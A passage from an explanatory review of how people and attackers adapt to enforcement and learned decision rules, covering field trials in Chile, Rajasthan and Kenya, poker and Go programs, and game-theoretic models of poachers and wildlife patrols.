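Each night, the program picked bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in its prepared strategy. It then calculated how to respond to them and added the results to that strategy. For these bets, it looked for an approximate equilibrium strategy rather than a best response to how the professionals had been using them, which avoided the retrained patrol's mistake. If the professionals stopped making a bet, the response to it went unused but did no harm.

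Libratus won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), a margin far too large to be explained by luck. The match doesn't show how much the overnight repairs contributed, because nobody tested a version without them. Libratus also recalculated its strategy in detail during the later part of each hand, which may have mattered more than the repairs.

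### What games leave out

In Go and poker, both sides know from the rules which moves are legal and who has won. Even so, the first attack on KataGo worked only because the rules used in computer Go differ from the way people customarily play. In taxation, people may argue for years about whether a scheme was legal, so neither side has a clear result to learn from.

Results also arrive quickly in games. Libratus could repair its strategy every night because it saw every bet its opponents made. But a bank may not learn for weeks that a payment was fraudulent, and a customs service may never learn of smuggled cargo that it missed. Such defenders could keep using a policy long after an opponent had found its weakness.

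In Go, losing a practice game does almost no harm. Tseng and colleagues note that the original ring adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked. A smuggler who lost a cargo at each failed attempt would probably have given up long before that. The risk of such losses gives less protection once somebody has succeeded, because others can copy the method, as human players did with the ring attack.

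The sudden success also shows a risk in testing a policy by training adversaries against it. An adversary that has stopped improving may have reached its limit or be close to a breakthrough, and its results so far can look the same in both cases.

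## Randomised field trials with people who learn the rule

To find out how people adapt to policies outside games, researchers have randomly assigned different policies to comparable places or people. This helps to separate people's reactions to a policy from changes that would have happened anyway. A cold spell or a rise in fuel prices should affect every group about equally, so a difference between groups that is too large to be chance comes from the policy. Goodhart had no such comparison for Britain's banks, because the new rules applied to all of them at once.

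### Fish inspections in Chile

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish breed. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to vary how it enforced the 2015 ban. Fish vendors travel between street markets in groups, or circuits, and typically visit each market twice a week. The researchers randomly chose 83 of 106 circuits for inspection. In 39 of these, inspectors kept to a regular timetable, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine, and in the other 44 the days changed from week to week. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned 34 of the 83 circuits to two inspections a week and the other 49 to one. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and had to pay a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The inspectors followed their instructions without knowing about the study.

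Vendors were unlikely to admit to illegal sales, so 29 mystery shoppers tried to buy hake from them. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls during the ban, and asked for hake even when none was on display.

| Inspections | Effect on the share of stalls selling hake | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | −19 points | 9 |
| Predictable | −6 points | 8 |
| Once a week | −16 points | 9 |
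| Twice a week | −7 points | 10 |

These effects are in addition to a 36-point fall in the comparison markets over the same month. If the two timetables worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the one between 19 and 6 would arise by chance in about 4% of such trials (p = 0.036). The gap between frequent and infrequent inspections would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.28), so there is little evidence from the trial that inspecting less often works better. The effect of unpredictable inspections is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 38 points, partly because only nine circuits had neither inspections nor the publicity campaign that the researchers tested at the same time.

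### How inspections can teach vendors to cheat

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which each visit teaches a vendor two things: how likely inspections are, and how to get past them. Let v be the profit from selling hake, F the fine, θ the vendor's estimate of the chance of an inspection, g the chance that hiding the fish fools the inspector, and c the cost of hiding it. The vendor then expects to earn:

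- v − θF from selling openly
- v − θ(1 − g)F − c from selling hidden fish
- 0 from not selling.

The estimate θ starts at the vendor's initial belief and moves towards the share of days on which inspectors have come. The chance g rises with the number of visits, as the vendor learns, for example, that inspectors rarely open the coolers at the back. Suppose the profit is 10, the fine is 200 and the cost of hiding is 1.

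| | θ | g | Sell openly | Sell hidden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visit | 4% | 10% | 2 | 1.8 | Sell openly |
| After two visits | 15% | 20% | −20 | −15 | Don't sell |
| After five visits | 15% | 75% | −20 | 1.5 | Sell hidden |

The first visits deter the vendor from selling hake, but later ones lead the vendor to start selling it again. More frequent inspections speed up both changes, so their overall effect depends on when it is measured. In the paper's simulations, frequent inspections do better than less frequent ones at first, worse from about the 12th period to the 24th, and then better again. The model could therefore have fit either result on frequency. It also doesn't imply that an agency should inspect less often in a campaign that lasts for years.

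The mystery shoppers found vendors adopting new tricks. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it only to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors rarely fined anyone for it. Many of these vendors told the shoppers that the fish was actually fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

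After inspections began, 7.2% of vendors in inspected circuits sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. No vendors did either in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. In closer uninspected markets, about 4% did one or the other, which suggests that news of the inspections had spread.

By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks. After a fourth visit, almost all of them were. The share dipped after three visits, when few stalls were selling, and part of the overall rise may not reflect learning. If inspections drove out the vendors who sold openly, the share using tricks would rise even if no one had learned a new one. But no vendors in distant markets used the tricks, which shows that at least some vendors took them up because of the inspections. The researchers had not specified their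 tests of the learning model in advance, so these patterns are weaker evidence than the comparison of timetables.

Inspections cut sales of fresh hake on open display by 18 percentage points, but when the researchers also counted hidden and "frozen" fish, the effect shrank to 13 points and was no longer statistically significant. An enforcement agency that counted only the fish on display would have overestimated its success, and a program trained on its records would have made the same mistake.

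Vendors facing a regular timetable had the simpler option of selling on other days or at another market. The same vendors sold more hake, and were less likely to hide it, in markets where they had not met an inspector than in markets where they had. Among vendors with the same number of visits, those who had met inspectors in several markets and on different weekdays cut their sales by 9 points more than those who had always met them in one market on one weekday. This comparison is not randomised, because the fisheries service chose which market in a circuit to inspect, partly for convenience, but the result fits the smuggler's switch to road B.

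The publicity campaign used letters, flyers and posters to ask people not to buy hake in September. It cut availability by about 13 points, nearly as much as inspections did on average, and vendors in areas with only the campaign didn't hide or "freeze" any fish. Hiding hake doesn't help a vendor whose customers don't want it. The government later expanded the campaign.

### Drink-driving checks in Rajasthan

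Before 2010, the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, report a trial with 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. At each station, the police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Seventy-five stations, chosen at random, then put every checkpoint at the top-ranked place and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week. Another 72 moved their checkpoints among the three places on random days, and 76 had no campaign. Campaigns lasted one to three months, with one to three checkpoints a week.

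The fixed checkpoint is the policy a defender would learn from past behaviour, like "always A" in the two-road example. The defender puts it wherever the most offenders used to be.

| Change compared with no campaign | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of campaign together | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed checkpoints | −8% | −22% |

(The first row averages over ordinary officers and special teams that ran some of the checkpoints. The other two rows are for ordinary officers. The paper's abstract attributes the 17% and 25% to rotation alone, but its tables give them for all campaigns.)

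Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on accidents or deaths. Rotating checkpoints clearly reduced accidents, and by significantly more than fixed ones did (p = 0.013). The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The effect of rotation falls just short of statistical significance, and the difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints could easily be chance (p = 0.49). A typical station had only about one night accident a month, so even a large percentage change involves few events.

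Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The police caught an average of 1.3 drunk drivers or motorcyclists per checkpoint. This number fell by about 0.1 each week of the campaign at fixed sites but barely changed at rotating ones. More checkpoints per week also meant fewer arrests per checkpoint at fixed sites, but not at rotating ones. Where checkpoints rotated, the fall in accidents lasted through the three months after the campaign.

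In a final round of checks at the second-best site in each area, police caught 32% fewer drunk drivers in areas with fixed checkpoints than in areas without a campaign. This was surprising because stations with fixed checkpoints had never used that site, so drunk drivers avoiding the first road might have moved there. The 32% average is imprecise, but a further analysis found a significant reduction that faded over about 39 days. In areas with rotating checkpoints, police caught 63% fewer.

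Rotation also put checkpoints on three roads instead of one, and on random days instead of a favourite day, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from covering more roads and how much from being hard to predict. Police also failed to carry out over a third of the scheduled checkpoints, although the proportion was similar for both kinds of campaign.

### What drivers expected

Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of learning to the data to explain why drivers avoided a road without checkpoints. Each night in the model, a driver who has been drinking takes one of three roads or stays home. Drivers learn about checkpoints only by meeting them, so someone who stays home learns nothing. A driver who takes a road and meets no police can't tell whether the campaign has ended or the police are elsewhere that night.

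The estimates suggest that drivers expected a campaign to last only a few days. During a campaign, they expected a checkpoint on 14.5% of nights on the first road, 11.9% on the second and 6.2% on the third. Meeting police on the first road therefore made the second seem risky too, and drivers avoided it without testing it. They were more willing to try the third road, and kept using it when they found no police there.

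Banerjee and colleagues then calculated how a station could best use 20 checkpoints over at most 120 days. The best use depends heavily on what drivers believe at the start.

| Drivers' beliefs | Campaign announced? | Best length | Checkpoints on the first road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
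| Correct | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct | Yes | More than 22 days | Any share from 5% to 95% | 100% |

Given what drivers actually believed, the police need a long campaign on all three roads to convince them that none is safe. Drivers with correct beliefs already know how long a campaign lasts and how the police divide their checkpoints, so they only need to learn that a campaign has started. The quickest way to show them is to put 18 of the 20 checkpoints on the road that drunk drivers use most. The police still need the remaining two checkpoints on the other roads, because drivers would otherwise know those roads had no police and switch to them.

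This limits the case for spreading checks evenly, but the best policy is still a mixed strategy. It concentrates checks on one road while keeping enough risk of a check on the others, like the patrol that covers road A three nights in four.

The risk needed to deter drunk drivers depends on how much they fear a checkpoint. In the model, they fear it so much, compared with the benefit of driving drunk, that a 1-in-20 chance of meeting one deters almost everybody. The estimate of this fear is very uncertain, with a standard error nearly as large as the estimate itself. If drivers were much less afraid, the police might need more than two checkpoints on the other roads. No one has tried the 20-day campaign on a population with correct beliefs, and the model could be tested only against the data used to estimate it.

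### An app that paid people to fool it

People chose the policies in Chile and Rajasthan, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested rules that a program had learned from data. Their trial imitated lenders in Kenya who decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones. The paper cites a case in which a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

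The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their calls, texts, battery use and much else. The app offered each person a new "challenge" every week, of one of these types:

- In a control week, the payment didn't depend on how people used their phones, which showed their natural behaviour.
- In a simple challenge, the app paid for one behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each evening text.
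- In a complex challenge, the app paid according to a learned rule. One of these offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the person was a high earner.

For the complex challenges, the researchers randomly assigned people to a standard rule or to one that accounted for manipulation. They told some people only what the app was meant to predict, and showed others the whole formula and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts.

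### Measuring the cost of manipulation

Suppose a rule pays α + βx for a behaviour x, such as the number of texts a person sends in a week. Someone who would naturally send x<sub>0</sub> texts can send more, at a cost of ½c(x − x<sub>0</sub>)². Each further text is a little more trouble than the last, and the person keeps going until the next one costs as much as it pays. This happens when c(x − x<sub>0</sub>) = β, so

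x = x<sub>0</sub> + β/c.

Control weeks give x<sub>0</sub>, and the simple challenges give c, which is β divided by the average increase in the number of texts when the app pays β per text. The app set β at random, so the people offered a high rate didn't differ systematically from those offered a low one.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
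| Outgoing calls | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Incoming calls | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Outgoing calls that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.5 |

The order makes sense, since texts are cheap and receiving a call requires another person's help. People at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

The formula simplifies people's behaviour in two ways. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula implies, but people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. Paying for one behaviour could also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The researchers could not estimate most of these side effects precisely and set them all to zero.

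### The adjusted rule

Let y<sub>i</sub> be the payment that person i ought to get, given their true income or other characteristic. The standard method chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y<sub>i</sub> − α − βx<sub>0i</sub>)²,

while the adjusted method minimises the average of

(y<sub>i</sub> − α − β(x<sub>0i</sub> + β/c<sub>i</sub>))².

With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and c becomes a matrix of costs. This is Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg training, except that people's response comes from an experiment instead of an assumption about their costs.

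If manipulation were equally easy for everyone, all scores would rise by the same amount and the rule could subtract it. The bank in the earlier loan example could do this by raising its threshold, because inflating a score was equally hard for every applicant. The damage that remains comes from differences in how easily people can manipulate their scores. Suppose the natural score x<sub>0</sub> equals the right payment and has mean 0 and variance 1. Half the population can't change their scores, and for the other half c is 0.5, so they raise theirs by 2β.

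| Rule | Mean squared error on the training data | Once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: pay x | 0 | 2 |
| Subtract the average gain: pay x − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted: pay 0.59x − 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Pay everyone 0 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the average gain still overpays the people who can manipulate their scores and underpays everyone else, and here it does no better than ignoring the score. The adjusted rule gives the score less weight, so people have less reason to change it, and any change has less effect on the payment. However, the adjusted rule is less accurate on the training data.

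The real rules show the same trade-off. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the standard rule for guessing income paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. It also paid a little for each text received. The adjusted rule paid 0.54 cents per outgoing call, deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent, and paid nothing for texts received. It also deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, since these were harder to manipulate.

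### What disclosure cost

The researchers judged each rule by the root mean squared difference between what it paid people and what it should have paid them. The first row comes from the main text of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). The last two rows come from its online appendix and pool the results for all the characteristics the app predicted.

| Typical error | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
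|---|---|---|
| Predicted from control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the adjusted rule's by about 11%. For the adjusted rule, the paper instead reports a 9.3% increase, which compares the disclosed adjusted rule with the secret standard one. When both rules were public, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

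The table also shows that once people knew the standard formula, its error was 27% larger than predicted from the control weeks. While the formula was secret, the error was only 3% larger, because people guessed badly. When people knew only what the app was looking for, most of their estimated changes in behaviour lowered their pay. Those trying to look like high earners, for example, seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, although this could be chance.

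Secrecy therefore worked well here, unlike in Shao and colleagues' lending example, where applicants relied on outdated rules. But each secret challenge lasted only a week, whereas the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to experiment. The researchers also never gave anyone a secret challenge after showing them the formula for the same characteristic.

### Doubts about the Kenyan figures

A check in the appendix complicates the estimate of 23%. Some participants had already practised the behaviours rewarded by the rule they later faced, in simple challenges that paid for the same behaviours. Without these people, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure appeared to reduce it. The secret figure is very imprecise, and the drop may well be noise, but the estimated effect of disclosure depends on who is in the sample. The adjusted rule still did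 better than the standard rule under disclosure, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68.

The researchers also chose characteristics to predict partly because the standard and adjusted rules for them differed enough to make the comparison more informative. This choice probably exaggerates how much the adjustment would help with a typical prediction.

Phone records also predicted some of these characteristics poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income and in scores on an intelligence test. Even without manipulation, a rule that explains 3% of the variation has a typical error only about 1.5% smaller than that of paying everybody the same amount. Other characteristics, such as the number of texts a person had sent in their first week, were much more closely related to phone use.

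The model of manipulation correctly predicted that the adjusted rule would have a smaller error than the standard rule when both were disclosed, but it overstated the difference. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the adjusted rule, close to the actual $4.13, and $7.78 for the standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. An organisation may therefore be able to choose a more robust rule without measuring very precisely how hard each behaviour is to fake, as long as it can tell which ones are easy.

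Rough guesses might sometimes be enough to replace the experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. Costs calculated from their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule for predicting income that used these guesses still achieved most of the improvement of a rule based on the experiment. For predicting intelligence, the guesses made no useful difference.

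Björkegren and colleagues also used their estimates to simulate repeated retraining of the standard rule. After about four rounds it did nearly as well as the adjusted rule, but then it got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up less accurate than with no retraining. Both simulations use the model that overestimated the damage to the standard rule, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

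### Comparing the trials

| | Chile | Rajasthan | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the policy | Officials and researchers | Police chiefs and researchers | A learning program |
| How people learned it | From inspections | From meeting checkpoints | The app showed them the formula |
| Time to adapt | Under a month | One to three months | One week |
| Cost of a failed attempt | $200 and the fish | A fine and a night without the vehicle, or longer | A smaller payment |

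Only the Kenyan trial tested machine-learned rules, and its researchers openly invited participants to game them. The participants broke no law and had nothing to hide. A real borrower might try harder, because a loan can be worth more than a few dollars, or might hold back for fear of losing access to credit. The vendors and drivers were breaking the law for their own reasons, which makes their reactions more realistic, but the policies they faced were not machine-learned.

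The police chiefs' choice of the best site comes closest to filling this gap, because it was also a best response to past behaviour. Such a policy can work against people who learn slowly, but drivers in Rajasthan learned quickly enough that one to three months of checks at the best site did not significantly reduce accidents.

In all three trials, the side setting the policy kept to its plan while the other side adapted. The Chilean inspectors didn't start opening the coolers when vendors began hiding fish in them, and the police didn't move the fixed checkpoints when arrests fell. The trials therefore measure people's first reaction to a policy, which may be larger or smaller than their reaction after both sides have responded to each other several times.

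## Laboratory security games and wildlife patrols

In a laboratory, researchers can have people play the attackers against a learning program that defends, and let both sides keep responding to each other. One group that runs such experiments also builds patrol planners for real use. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) trace the group's work back to 2007 and a system that randomised police patrols at Los Angeles airport. Attacks on airports are so rare that there was almost no record to learn from, so safety experts had to estimate what an attacker would value. Poaching produces far more data, and rangers at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove over a thousand snares a year. The group could therefore try to learn poachers' choices from past attacks.

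### Attackers who don't always choose the best target

Many Stackelberg models assume that attackers always pick the most profitable target, but people are less consistent. Quantal response is a model in which people choose better targets more often, but not always. If an attack on target i earns the attacker U<sub>i</sub> on average, the probability that they choose it is

q<sub>i</sub> = exp(λU<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(λU<sub>j</sub>).

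The number λ measures how strongly attackers favour better targets. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the best target.

In a simple example, a park has three areas and one team of rangers, who visit one area a day. A snare the rangers miss earns the poacher 6, 4 or 2, depending on the area, and a snare they find earns nothing.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
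|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings if rangers miss the snare | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of a patrol | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Average earnings | 3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of snares if λ = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of snares if λ = 1 | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Share of snares if λ = 5 | 73% | 27% | Under 1% |

The defender estimates λ by finding the value that makes the recorded attacks most probable, then looks for the patrol that does best against the attacks the model predicts. The model allows for attackers reacting to the patrol. With λ = 1, for example, moving a tenth of the patrols from area 3 to area 1 cuts area 1's predicted share of the snares to 33% and raises area 2's to 49%. But the model assumes that λ stays the same under every patrol, much as the economists Lucas criticised assumed a fixed θ.

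A more flexible version, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), replaces λU<sub>i</sub> with a weighted sum of the chance of a patrol, the reward for success, and the penalty for failure. The defender learns the weights from past data.

### Five rounds against human poachers

In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) recruited people online to play poachers in a park with 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger at any time. Players could see each cell's reward, penalty and probability of having a ranger, but not where the rangers were. Each player placed a snare in one cell.

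The researchers compared four models with the maximin patrol, using several arrangements of the park's animals. Each model had its own group of players. In the first round, every group faced the maximin patrol because there were no attacks to learn from yet. After each round, the program fitted its model to the attacks so far and computed a new patrol, which the same players returned to face. Each group started with 42 to 49 people, and an average of 38 finished all five rounds, which took about 2.3 weeks.

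| Model | How it treats attackers | Result against maximin |
|---|---|---|
| SUQR | One set of weights for everyone | Worse in round 2; better in rounds 3 to 5 in one park layout, and by round 5 in another |
| Robust SUQR | Plans for the worst of the weights seen so far | Worse in round 2; better in rounds 4 and 5 in one layout |
| Bayesian SUQR | Different weights for each attack | Worse in round 2; never made up its losses |
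| SHARP | Also uses past success and failure | No loss in round 2; well ahead in total after five rounds |

The losses in round 2 could be very large. In one layout, the defender's average payoff was −5.26 with SUQR, −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. SUQR's total payoff took all five rounds to overtake maximin's in one layout and never did in the other. If each round were a three-month patrol season, rangers using SUQR would have done worse for over a year than if they had ignored the data.

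Kar and colleagues attribute these losses to the kind of data the models had, not the amount. The first map contained only a few different patrol probabilities, so the models had to extrapolate how players would respond to other probabilities. The models improved in later rounds, as players faced new patrols with a wider range of probabilities.

The original SUQR also made a stranger mistake. When the researchers fitted it to the first round, it gave a positive weight to the chance of meeting a ranger, as if players were attracted to guarded cells. The best patrol against such people never varies, which leaves some cells permanently open. In fact, players avoided heavily guarded cells but took too little notice of moderate risks. The researchers therefore replaced the true probability p in all four models with

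f(p) = δp<sup>γ</sup> / (δp<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>).

One of the paper's examples uses δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4. With these values, players treat a 25% risk as if it were 14% and a 70% risk as if it were 94%.

### What SHARP added

After a successful attack, 75% of players chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. Chance decided whether a ranger was in the chosen cell, but players who picked lightly guarded cells succeeded more often. If those players also tend to repeat their choices, part of the gap reflects differences between players rather than the effect of the last attack's outcome.

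SHARP gives each kind of cell a score for each round:

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures).

The average of these scores, A, runs from −1 to 1. SHARP then multiplies the weights on animals and on the penalty by 1 + dA, and the weights on patrols and on distance by 1 − dA. A cell where snares have worked therefore looks richer and safer to the simulated poacher. In the paper's example, one round of unbroken success makes a kind of cell about three times as likely to attract a snare, relative to cells whose scores haven't changed. If no player has seen a kind of cell, SHARP estimates its score from the five most similar kinds that players have seen.

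The factor d controls how much weight SHARP gives these scores. It is 1/4 after the first of five rounds and rises to 1 after the fourth. When the researchers set d to 1 from the start, SHARP did worse than the full version but better than SUQR, so both using past results and giving less weight to a short record helped. However, d depends only on the number of rounds, so it would rise even if the patrol never changed and the record became no more varied.

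Players in these games also knew the exact probability of meeting a ranger in every cell. A real poacher has to work this out from experience, so past success and failure may matter more to poachers than they did to the players.

### More data or more varied data

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2016), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, calculated how many recorded attacks are enough to learn a model like SUQR. With probability at least 1 − δ, its prediction error will be within α of the lowest that any model of this type could achieve if the number of attacks is proportional to

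(1/α²) × (log(1/δ) + T log(T/α)),

where T is the number of targets. Halving α takes slightly more than four times as many attacks. For a much more flexible model, the corresponding formula contains T<sup>T+1</sup>, which is 100 billion for ten targets. This is an upper limit and can be far too pessimistic, because the flexible model predicted real poaching in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park better than SUQR did, with only 655 recorded attacks.

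Accurate predictions may not lead to a good patrol, though. The first guarantee covers only patrols like those in the record. Sinha and colleagues give the extreme case in which every recorded attack was a response to the same bad patrol. A model could then predict those attacks perfectly and still not help find a better patrol.

To guarantee a good result, the record must include patrols close to the best one and close to the one the model recommends. Nobody knows the best patrol in advance, so the record needs variety. Even then, the guarantee is weak. One term in the possible loss is 2√(2Δ), where Δ is the cube root of the prediction error. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a prediction error of 0.001 still allows a loss of 0.89 from this term.

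Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016) proved in *Three Strategies to Success* that a defender can learn how attackers choose targets from their responses to three sufficiently different patrols, if attackers follow quantal response and each target's value changes in a straight line with its patrol probability. In a park with three areas, each line has a slope and a height, which makes six unknowns. Only differences between areas affect the attacks, so one height can be set to zero, leaving five unknowns. Comparing how often attackers chose areas 1 and 2 with how often they chose area 3 gives two equations per patrol, so the defender needs three patrols to get at least five equations.

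This works because attackers who sometimes choose worse targets reveal something about all the targets, while a perfectly rational attacker reveals only their favourite. But Haghtalab and colleagues assume that attackers always respond to the same patrol in the same way, whereas the players in the poaching game changed their choices after a failure.

### When a worse prediction gives a better patrol

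Some prediction errors matter much more than others. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with one guard and three targets that are equally important to the defender. A perfectly rational attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The last row of the table gives a worked example of a small error.

| Defender's estimate of the values | Largest error | Resulting patrol | Chance that the attack succeeds |
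|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 (correct) | 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.20 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% |
| 0.38, 0.38, 0.24 | 0.04 | 44%, 44%, 12% | 56% |

The large error is harmless because the third target needs no guard, but the small error takes protection away from the targets the attacker prefers.

Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict attacks as accurately as possible. Decision-focused learning computes the best patrol against the model's predictions, estimates how that patrol would have done against the recorded attackers, and adjusts the model to improve this result. In tests on data from single-round games with human attackers, decision-focused models had 2–20% higher prediction error than ordinarily trained ones, but their patrols earned the defender more. The advantage was statistically significant in games with 24 targets and borderline in games with 8.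 In simulations, the decision-focused model made its larger errors on targets that contributed little to the defender's result.

The method relies on a model like SUQR to estimate how attackers would have responded to a different patrol. It can therefore correct for a shortage of data, but not for attackers who change how they respond.

### Attackers who mislead the model

Gan and colleagues studied an attacker that misled a learning defender by faking its values. An attacker can also pretend to be careless. In the park with three areas, a perfectly rational poacher would put every snare in area 1, where it earns 3. The rangers would infer a high λ and switch to covering area 1 on 60% of days and area 2 on 40%, which limits the poacher to 2.4.

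If the poacher instead spreads snares evenly, they earn about 2.5 at first, but the rangers infer that λ is zero. The rangers now expect a third of the snares in each area wherever they patrol, so they guard area 1 every day. The poacher then moves to area 2 and earns 4. Over two equal periods, the deception earns about 6.5 per daily snare, compared with 5.4 for honest play.

Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, simulated an attacker who plans deceptions over four or eight rounds while the defender keeps relearning its model of the attacker. In four-round games with 12 targets, an attacker who correctly assumed that the defender used quantal response earned 1.03 per round, compared with 0.03 without deception. An attacker who made the same assumption wrongly still earned 0.41 if the defender used SUQR and 0.20 if it used SHARP. In games with 12 targets, deception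 backfired when the attacker planned for SHARP but the defender used quantal response. The defender lost significantly from the deception whether or not the attacker had guessed its model correctly.

These figures probably overstate the effect of deception alone. In the comparison without deception, both sides played the equilibrium, so the defender wasn't learning. Part of the attacker's gain may come from the defender modeling a perfectly rational attacker as a careless one. The gain per round was also smaller over eight rounds than over four, because the attacker gives up something with each deception and has fewer rounds left to benefit from the late ones.

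In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, Butler, Nguyen and Sinha studied a defence against one deceptive attacker who hides among ordinary ones. The defender tries possible values of λ for the ordinary attackers and works out the λ the deceiver would have made it learn in each case. It keeps the values that lead to the λ it actually learned, then chooses the patrol with the best guaranteed result across that range, allowing for the deceiver's best attack.

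In simulations, this defence significantly raised the defender's payoff. The payoff still fell as the deceiver's share of the attacks grew, but much more gradually than the steep decline seen without the defence. The paper shows the improvement in graphs and gives no overall percentage. The defender also has to know what share of the attacks is deceptive, which a ranger can't tell by looking at a snare.

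### PAWS in Uganda and Cambodia

The group's wildlife system is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security. It divides a park into one-square-kilometre cells, predicts where rangers would find signs of poaching, and plans patrol routes. It originally used Bayesian SUQR, the model that did worst overall in the online games. Behavioural models of this kind were only partly successful with real records, which contained few finds and omitted the many snares that rangers had missed. Later versions use general machine-learning methods, with the previous period's patrol effort as one input.

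Perrault, Fang and colleagues describe the first two field tests, and *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports the later ones.

| Park | Design | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, Uganda | Two rarely patrolled areas with high predicted risk, for one month | Three sets of snares, more than in 91% of past months |
| Queen Elizabeth, Uganda | 27 areas with high or low predicted risk, for eight months | Ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in high-risk areas |
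| Murchison Falls, Uganda | Areas with high, medium or low predicted risk | Poaching in 38 cells |
| Srepok, Cambodia | Areas with high, medium or low predicted risk | Over 1,000 snares in one month |

Xu and colleagues call the first test inconclusive because it had no control group. In the second test, only 9% of the areas were high-risk, so the tenfold difference depends on a small part of the park. The later tests added a middle category, and rangers' finds broadly followed the predicted order. Together, the tests are good evidence that PAWS can identify places where rangers will find more snares.

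These field tests are much weaker evidence that PAWS reduces poaching, because none of them compared patrols planned by PAWS with the routes rangers would otherwise have taken. The thousand snares found in Srepok could reflect better routes, more effort or a great deal of poaching. The group made a direct comparison on the Los Angeles subway in 2013, where officers following its patrol schedules caught significantly more fare evaders over 21 days than officers following the usual ones. However, that test was short, and counting the people caught doesn't show how many were deterred.

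### Did poachers react?

The best evidence of a reaction comes from past patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) reports a model that predicts whether rangers will detect poaching in a cell from how much they patrolled it before and how much they are patrolling it now. Including current effort matters because rangers who walk further find more. In every version of the analysis, cells that had been patrolled more had less poaching, which suggests deterrence. Poaching was higher where neighbouring cells had been patrolled more, which suggests that some poachers moved to nearby cells.

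*Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) found that past detections of illegal activity had a clearer deterrent effect than the distance that rangers had walked. If so, rangers could deter more poaching without extra staff by searching where snares are likely. The paper does not establish how much poaching the patrols prevent across the whole park.

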